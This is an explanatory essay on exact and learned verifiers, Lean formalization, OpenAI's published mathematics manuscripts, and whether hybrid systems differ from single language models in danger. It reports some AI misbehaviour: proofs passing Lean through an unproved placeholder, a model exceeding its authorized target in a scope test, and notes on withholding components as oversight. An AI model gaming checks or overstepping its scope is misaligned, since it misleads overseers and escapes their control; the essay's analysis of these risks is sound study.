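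Lean can process a file that contains an incomplete proof, because it lets a user write a placeholder that assumes a result without proving it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that an audit of one model on one benchmark rejected 19 of 44 proofs that Lean had processed, because they relied on the placeholder. Rewarding such files in training would teach the model to use the placeholder, so the check must also reject placeholders and unapproved axioms.

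When exact checks take a lot of compute, a learned verifier can filter proposals first. Suppose a learned check takes 1 unit of compute and an exact check takes 100. Checking all 10,000 proposals from the opening example exactly would take 1,000,000 units. Filtering them first takes 10,000 units, and running the exact check on the 665 that pass takes another 66,500, for a total of 76,500. Some of those exact checks are wasted on the 190 wrong proposals that pass the filter, but the exact check rejects them, so every proposal it accepts is correct. The filter also wrongly rejects 25 of the 500 correct proposals.

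This design needs an exact check that is fast enough and proposals in a form that the check can process. Formalizing a proof takes extra work, but it needn't take longer than finding the proof. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI reported that its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, took 88 hours to develop and 17 hours to formalize and verify.

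### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) extended exact checking beyond formal mathematics by proposing self-proving models. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes these models as demonstrating the correctness of their outputs to a fixed, hand-designed verifier.

The test case was the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 212 and 159, the model answers 53 and also gives the integers 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 53 divides both 212 and 159, and that 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53. The second check shows that any number dividing both 212 and 159 must also divide 53, so no common divisor can be larger. The verifier therefore rejects every wrong answer, however the model was trained. If a model answers 1, for example, no integers pass the second check, because every integer combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

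The underlying idea is the interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited computing time questions a prover with unlimited computing power. In the usual definition, given in *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021), the verifier accepts a true claim with high probability if the prover follows the protocol, and rejects a false claim with high probability whatever the prover does. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes a bound on false acceptance that holds for every prover strategy from an average error over a distribution of tasks, a distinction that matters for learned verifiers. KataGo's value network had, at best, an assurance about its average error.

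An interactive verifier may accept a false claim by chance, but repetition makes this less likely. If a false claim passes one round with probability at most 1/2, whatever the prover does, it passes 20 rounds with probability at most about one in a million, because the verifier draws new random questions each time. Repeating a learned check doesn't have this effect when the error is in the weights. A network that consistently misclassifies a certain kind of step will probably still accept the same flawed proof on the 64th check.

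Training a self-proving model moves solving and proving into the weights but leaves the verifier outside. The guarantee covers only the proofs that the verifier accepts. The model may fail to prove a correct answer, and its success rate is still an average over the inputs tested. Each kind of problem also needs its own proof format, and nobody knows one for many everyday requests.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

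In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results that its model had also formalized in Lean, according to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026). On October 6 it published 722 more manuscripts, with less checking. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) notes that, according to the repository's documentation, about 42% of the main results have Lean formalizations. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results might contain errors.

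A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, including by repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the errors, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

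Mathematicians had read only a fraction of the material, so three withdrawals in a day don't give an error rate. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that lack Lean proofs.

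Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Readers need to know how many problems the model attempted so they can estimate how many wrong solutions a learned check would accept. If the check accepted wrong solutions to a hypothetical 1% of 4,000 problems, 40 wrong results would enter the collection. A Lean proof of the right statement removes this concern for any result that has one.

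Judgments without an exact check have already failed on research mathematics. OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems in February 2026 and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review". It had first considered one attempt likely correct, then reassessed it after experts criticized it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, all of which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The mistakes were in the written arguments, and the main conclusions survived revision.

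### What Lean leaves open

Lean confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but someone still has to compare that statement with the question asked. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts concerns two-dimensional simplicial complexes, which are shapes built from triangles. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) reports that the Lean version omits the two-dimensional requirement, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. Dropping a condition strengthens a theorem about every object of some kind, but it weakens a theorem that claims an object exists, because the example no longer has to meet that condition.

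A formal statement can also be true for a trivial reason. "Every whole number that is both even and odd is larger than a million" has a valid proof because no such number exists. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a statement in kinetic theory that Lean accepted but that was true only because a class of functions in it contained nothing but the zero function. A human reviewer noticed the problem.

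Selection can also favor such errors. Suppose a prover tries 1,000 open problems in Lean. It can prove ten as intended, and translation mistakes have made another 50 trivial. If it finds all 60 proofs, Lean correctly accepts them, but 50 don't answer the mathematicians' original questions. This can happen without the prover targeting the faulty statements, because they are the easiest to prove.

Faulty statements are common even after careful work. For the *Annals* dataset, researchers formalized 50 theorems by hand and reviewed the results. Language models then audited the formalizations and found mistakes in 11. For another seven theorems, the audits found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections of this kind by October 2, 2026.

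A formal proof may also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a wrong proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean was right to accept the theorem, but its acceptance did not support the written proof.

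Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so the paper's estimate is stronger than the one Lean verified. They accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

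The mismatch doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate has to check it separately. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation of mathematical text is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program will halt. That result concerns every possible text, so it doesn't prevent an expert from checking a particular statement.

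Checking the statement usually takes much less reading than checking the proof. A reviewer needs to read the final statement and the definitions it depends on, but not the lemmas used only in its proof, because Lean checks those. The main theorem of a Lean project on Brownian motion depends on 227 items. A selection tool described in *LeanReviewBench* picked 14 of them for people to compare with the intended mathematics.

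## Does the difference between a hybrid and a single model survive?

A trained network lacks the guarantee of an exact verifier. A reassuring argument about the risks of AI starts from this fact:

1. A language model can't plan or verify soundly by itself.
2. A system needs both abilities to be dangerous in many different situations.
3. Separate components, such as planners and exact verifiers, supply them.
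4. So progress in language models alone doesn't bring the danger.

Kambhampati and colleagues defend the claims about language models and separate components, and their LLM-Modulo loop combines the two. The conclusion about danger appears as a joke in a footnote, where Kambhampati writes that people could stop a rogue GPT-4 by giving it a simple planning problem. But his group is seriously concerned about the rush to build agents from language models, because a system that acts without being able to plan is likely to cause trouble.

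### Danger without guarantees

The word "soundly" appears in the argument's claim about language models but not in its claim about danger. If soundness means a guarantee, the claim about language models holds, because nobody has proved that a general-purpose language model always plans or judges correctly. But a system can be dangerous without such a guarantee, as burglars and armies are. If planning only means finding plans that usually work, the claim about danger is plausible, but the claim about language models is out of date. In the test by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools solved more problems than the best conventional planner.

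Guarantees matter more when failure has serious consequences. Kambhampati and colleagues trace several reported successes of language-model agents to forgiving environments, where an agent can recover from a bad action and try again. If each independent attempt works 20% of the time, at least one of ten will work 89% of the time. If the agent gets only one attempt and a single visible failure ends it, a plan of 20 steps that each work 95% of the time succeeds only 36% of the time. An exact verifier would help much more in the second case, provided that the verifier had an accurate description of the situation.

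Harmful behaviour also depends on what a system attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, exceeded the authorized target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own models, but the example shows that a more capable model doesn't always overstep more often.

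### The internalization reply

The reply to the skeptical argument also has premises:

1. Training on a verifier's feedback improves a network's proposals, even after the verifier is gone.
2. Similar training improves the network's judgment of proposals.
3. Both improvements carry over to problems unlike those in training.
4. So progress within the weights can supply what the skeptics assign to separate components.

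The evidence that training can narrow the gap between a hybrid and a single model is strongest for proposals. AlphaGo Zero's network without search played almost as well as AlphaGo Fan, a complete hybrid system. In language models, RLVR has mostly made them reliable at tasks they already solved occasionally. That is a weaker result for theories of learning, but the added reliability can still make an agent more dangerous.

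Kambhampati and colleagues give a reason in principle why this shouldn't work. A language model takes the same time to produce every token, whereas some yes-or-no questions, such as whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms, can take arbitrarily long to settle. This is a good objection to a one-token answer, but a model that writes out its working can spend more tokens on harder questions. Kambhampati and colleagues foresaw this response and answered that step-by-step prompts or training change the original prompt or training. That is true, but the internalization reply concerns what different training can achieve.

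The evidence on judging is mixed. In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues saw no reason to expect useful critiques from models trained only on correct data and not on corrections. Later experiments trained models on corrections, and their judging improved. Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that a model can't improve by generating and critiquing its own plans. Wu and Raghunathan's generator did improve that way, although its reward still depended on an answer key. DeepSeekMath-V2 is stronger evidence against the skeptics because it needed human ratings only in the earlier rounds of training, but its judgments still aren't guaranteed to be correct.

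The least secure premise is that what a model learns in training carries over to unfamiliar problems. In Corrêa and colleagues' test, models could still plan when the names in the problems were changed. But MuZero's learned simulator became less accurate in situations unlike its own play, and Go programs far above human level lost to a strategy they had never encountered in self-play. The reply therefore works against the claim that language models can't become competent planners, but not as an argument that training can replace exact verification.

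### Planning compiled into memory

Kambhampati's objection that fine-tuning only turns planning into retrieval would apply even if scores kept rising. He compares this to how people turn slow, deliberate reasoning into habit. His example is the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?", which may have tested analytical reasoning the first time an interviewer asked it but now mostly shows which candidates have studied interview questions. As the collection of practice questions grows, it becomes harder to tell whether someone solved a problem or remembered the answer.

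He doesn't dismiss shortcuts, which mathematicians use all the time, but he counts a hunch as reasoning only if the reasoner can establish from first principles that it is correct. This criterion helps explain why GPT-4's planning collapsed when researchers disguised the names, and why Leela's chess network kept its habit of safe play in positions where sacrificing a piece would win.

But compilation can produce more than a store of answers. Expert iteration compiles search into a network, and the resulting Hex networks chose good moves in positions that no search had examined. If that counts as "approximate retrieval", the term no longer implies that a network will fail on new problems. Kambhampati himself used disguised names to separate retrieval from planning, and random names lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance only slightly. Reasoning models also write out candidate solutions and test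 them. If such a model calculates that 8 ÷ (3 − 8/3) equals 24, and every step of the arithmetic is exact, it has shown that its guess was right.

Marcus's *A knockout blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, extends the objection to longer problems. It uses Apple's study of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs, to argue that reasoning models still fail outside their training distribution. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight discs and 1,023 for ten. If a model knew the method but made an error on average once every 1,200 steps, the rate implied by Rahmani's test of Code World Model, it would solve eight discs without error 81% of the time, ten discs 43% of the time, and fifteen discs almost never. If accuracy collapses as discs are added, the cause could therefore be either a missing method or imperfect execution.

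Letting the model write code partly separates the two. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025) notes that another research group got much better results on problems like Hanoi when models called code, so executing the moves was evidently a large part of the difficulty. But textbooks print the Hanoi program, so a model could have retrieved it, and Kambhampati's question then applies to the program instead of the moves. New tasks with unfamiliar rules are a better test.

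### Three ways to draw the line

"Progress in language models alone" is ambiguous, because a model trained with an external verifier can run without one. Whether a system counts as a single model might depend on what its weights file contains, what developers used to train it, or what runs when someone uses it. Some familiar systems are single models by one of these criteria but not by another.

| System | By weights file | By training | By what runs |
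|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero playing with search | Single | Hybrid | Hybrid |
| Reasoning model without tools | Single | Hybrid | Single |
| Same model with a code interpreter | Single | Hybrid | Hybrid |

Each of the three weights files contains the numbers for one neural network. Classifying systems by their weights files shows what someone could copy, but it leaves out the search that AlphaZero needs to play at full strength. It also counts Sah's hand-designed calculator circuit as part of a single model.

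All three are hybrids if judged by how they were trained. AlphaZero learned from search and the rules of the game, and the reasoning model learned from an answer checker. Nearly every current reasoning model is a hybrid by this criterion, so the term hardly distinguishes anything. The criterion still helps with forecasting. If progress depends on verifiers during training, models should improve fastest where answers can be checked easily and accurately, as in mathematics and programming. Skeptics can keep this part of their position whether or not models need verifiers when in use.

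Most people use "hybrid" to describe the running system, so the classification changes whenever someone disables a tool. The definition also needs a threshold, since every language model depends on ordinary code to draw the next token. A reasonable threshold is that the outside program must work out or decide something about the problem. The component gap measures how much that program contributes, which is more informative than the label.

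### OpenAI's o3

Even the running system can be hard to classify when its developer doesn't publish the design. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of 100 unfamiliar puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, and 87.5% with about 172 times the computation. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI, proposed that o3 searches over possible chains of written reasoning, perhaps somewhat as AlphaZero searches over moves, and that an evaluator model "presumably" guides the search. He stressed that outsiders could only speculate.

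OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese gave a much simpler account. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, he posted that o1, the previous model, was "just an LLM trained with RL", and that o3 came from scaling up that reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI likewise thought that each could be a single language model producing text in the normal way. A social media post is weak evidence of a system's design, but McAleese, unlike Chollet, worked at the company.

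The published token counts for o3 give a little evidence on this. ARC Prize reports 6 samples per puzzle in the cheaper setting and 1,024 in the expensive one. Dividing the tokens by puzzles and samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both. Chollet explains the tens of millions of tokens per puzzle in the expensive setting by the number of paths the search explores, but they amount to 1,024 samples of ordinary length for a reasoning model. This fits many separate attempts at least as well as one search that grows with its budget. It doesn't settle what happens within a sample or how o3 chose its final answers, which could have involved a vote or an evaluator.

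Search-like text wouldn't show whether a model is a hybrid or a single network either. Lee and colleagues' small CountDown model tries expressions, marks them as failures and moves on, all within one network. So o3 may search, as Chollet says, and still be a single model, as McAleese says.

On either account, o3 had no exact verifier for its reasoning. Chollet noted that its "programs" are natural-language instructions that a computer can't run against the puzzle, and that a model evaluating them might make mistakes in unfamiliar situations. The o3 result therefore can't support the claim that soundness comes from separate components, even if o3 used an evaluator. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version from the one that produced this result.

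### Marcus and tool-using models

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since 2001 for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic programs such as ordinary code. He sees tool use as a vindication. By his account, GPT-2 was a pure language model, but o3 calling a Python interpreter is not. He also says tools raised the scores of xAI's Grok 4 on a difficult exam where more computation alone was bringing diminishing returns. Chollet, whom Marcus quotes, agrees with this use of "neurosymbolic" and applies the term to AlphaGo as well.

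This is correct as a description of a running system. But Marcus also applies the term "neurosymbolic" to reasoning models that iterate over several solutions and to models whose training data came from symbolic rules. By those standards, a reasoning model without any tools would be neurosymbolic too. Using the term this broadly makes a neurosymbolic system's success weaker evidence about whether a language model needs a separate component.

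In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus extends the claim to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its leaked source code included a file of 3,167 lines, much of it if-then rules with 486 branch points. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic rather than because of scaling. The leak shows that the rules exist, but measuring their contribution would require comparing the same model with and without them, and testing the same rules with a weaker model. Marcus offers neither comparison.

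Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element "probably a mistake" in remarks published in Scientific American. His objection has less force against a general interpreter. Li and colleagues' models learned to call Python from rewards for correct answers, and the interpreter contained no hand-written knowledge of the mathematics problems. Marcus can fairly call the result a hybrid, though Sutton can fairly attribute most of its ability to learning.

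Marcus's vindication offers little reassurance about danger. If tools make models much more capable and developers routinely attach them, the claim that language models alone aren't dangerous may be true of a system that few people run.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so an agent must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses, the programs that pass game states to the model and its actions back. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at different reasoning settings.

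| Reasoning effort | Standard: score, cost | Provider Adapter: score, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The gap is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 61.5 points with reasoning switched off, even though neither harness adds a planner or a verifier. The harnesses differ in their memory of what the model itself has produced.

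OpenAI had found the same thing earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the conversation raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI argues that these settings match how it trains and deploys its models. OpenAI has a commercial interest in recommending its own settings, but the explanation is plausible and consistent with ARC Prize's results for Astra.

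TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes two harnesses. But the headline overstates the harness's role. Similar settings raised Sol's score only to 38.3%, though on a different set of games, and Astra beat Sol by 55 points under the Standard harness. Both the weights and the harness mattered, and the harness contributed most when the model had useful information to remember.

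The three criteria give an odd result here. Astra's weights and training were the same in both tests. The running systems differed, but by the threshold above the Provider Adapter isn't a hybrid component, because it doesn't compute anything about the game. A program can add 36 points without planning, verifying or supplying information about the problem. An evaluation that removes "the tools" and treats what is left as the model alone could still miss a difference of this size.

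Astra's notes also complicate Marcus's position. The model invented a compact shorthand for objects, rules and plans, and used it to record moves in order, as in "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Marcus, in a post quoted by the forum user gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that the model builds and manipulates symbolic world models. He may be right that symbols are useful, but a single network both wrote and read the symbols here, so the case separates two claims he tends to make together, that AI needs symbols and that it needs a separate symbolic engine.

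The private games also test Kambhampati's objection, because a model can't retrieve the rules of a game it has never seen. Even 62.7% would be hard to reach by retrieval. Retrieval could still help with general habits of play, since 25 games are public and a developer could train on similar ones. ARC Prize also notes that its games have deterministic, closed-ended rules, unlike most of the world.

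### Giving the agent the component

A second reply to the skeptics is that if an agent needs a planner or verifier, a developer can attach one, and the agent is then just as dangerous as if the ability were in its weights. This reply doesn't depend on internalization. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves propose attaching such components, and they see no obvious harm in it, "unless of course the plans are aimed at achieving malicious goals".

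A language model can also write the separate component itself. In a travel-planning experiment, Kambhampati and colleagues' language models wrote the code for hard critics and several common-sense ones and, under light human supervision, listed which critics the task required. ARC Prize also examined Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model run code. Astra built board parsers, search algorithms and planners for each game. For a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what it observed. These planners were outside the model's weights, but the model had written them. The skeptical argument assumes that separate components are a bottleneck that progress in language models won't remove, but here a language model removed it by writing the components.

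The reply has limits. Someone has to supply the rules that an exact verifier applies, and Kambhampati and colleagues observe that writing a simulator can be substantial work. For tacit tasks such as improving an essay, nobody can write a sound verifier. A model can also misuse a component it has access to, as Hu and colleagues' worst tool user often did with Python's output. Kambhampati and colleagues accuse enthusiasts for agents of confusing acting with planning, because calling a service doesn't guarantee that the whole series of calls reaches the goal. In the games, Astra could test its simulators against an environment that responded immediately to every action, which a slow or hostile environment wouldn't do.

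### What location changes

Whether a component sits inside the weights may not determine how dangerous an agent is, but it does have practical consequences, including for cost. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional solver can be orders of magnitude cheaper than a language model on problems it can handle. Simulating an interpreter in tokens also wastes computation, though internalizing a search can reduce the computation needed for each move. The expensive o3 setting cost $4,560 per puzzle, compared with $26 for the cheaper setting and roughly $5 for a person, so a capability that depends on heavy search may be affordable for only a few tasks.

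Speed follows a similar pattern, because a real interpreter is faster than a simulated one and a network alone is faster than a search. For Astra, the outside program saved time. On the pairs of game and reasoning effort that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens.

A developer who hosts a model can also withhold an external component, refuse certain calls or require a person to approve them. The developer can't do this with an internalized ability, and removing it would require more training. The component gap estimates how much ability the system loses when a component is withheld. Cheng and colleagues' larger model kept most of its mathematical ability without Python. Withholding a planner does little if the agent can still use an interpreter to write another.

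An external verifier is easier to inspect than a network's own checking, because an engineer can read VAL's error messages or rerun the check. A network's written check may have no effect on its answer, and its internal judgment leaves no record that people can easily read. Memory can also be hard to inspect. In the Standard harness, everything that Astra carried forward was in visible notes, while the Provider Adapter, with which Astra scored higher, preserved a reasoning state that ARC Prize couldn't see.

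The last difference is that anyone who copies a model's weights, including a thief, gets the abilities stored in them but not the external components. This gives little protection when a component is easy to replace. Someone with AlphaZero's weights could rebuild the search from the published description, and someone with Astra's weights could store its reasoning between requests without OpenAI's adapter. A private simulator or a laboratory that measures new compounds would be much harder to replace.
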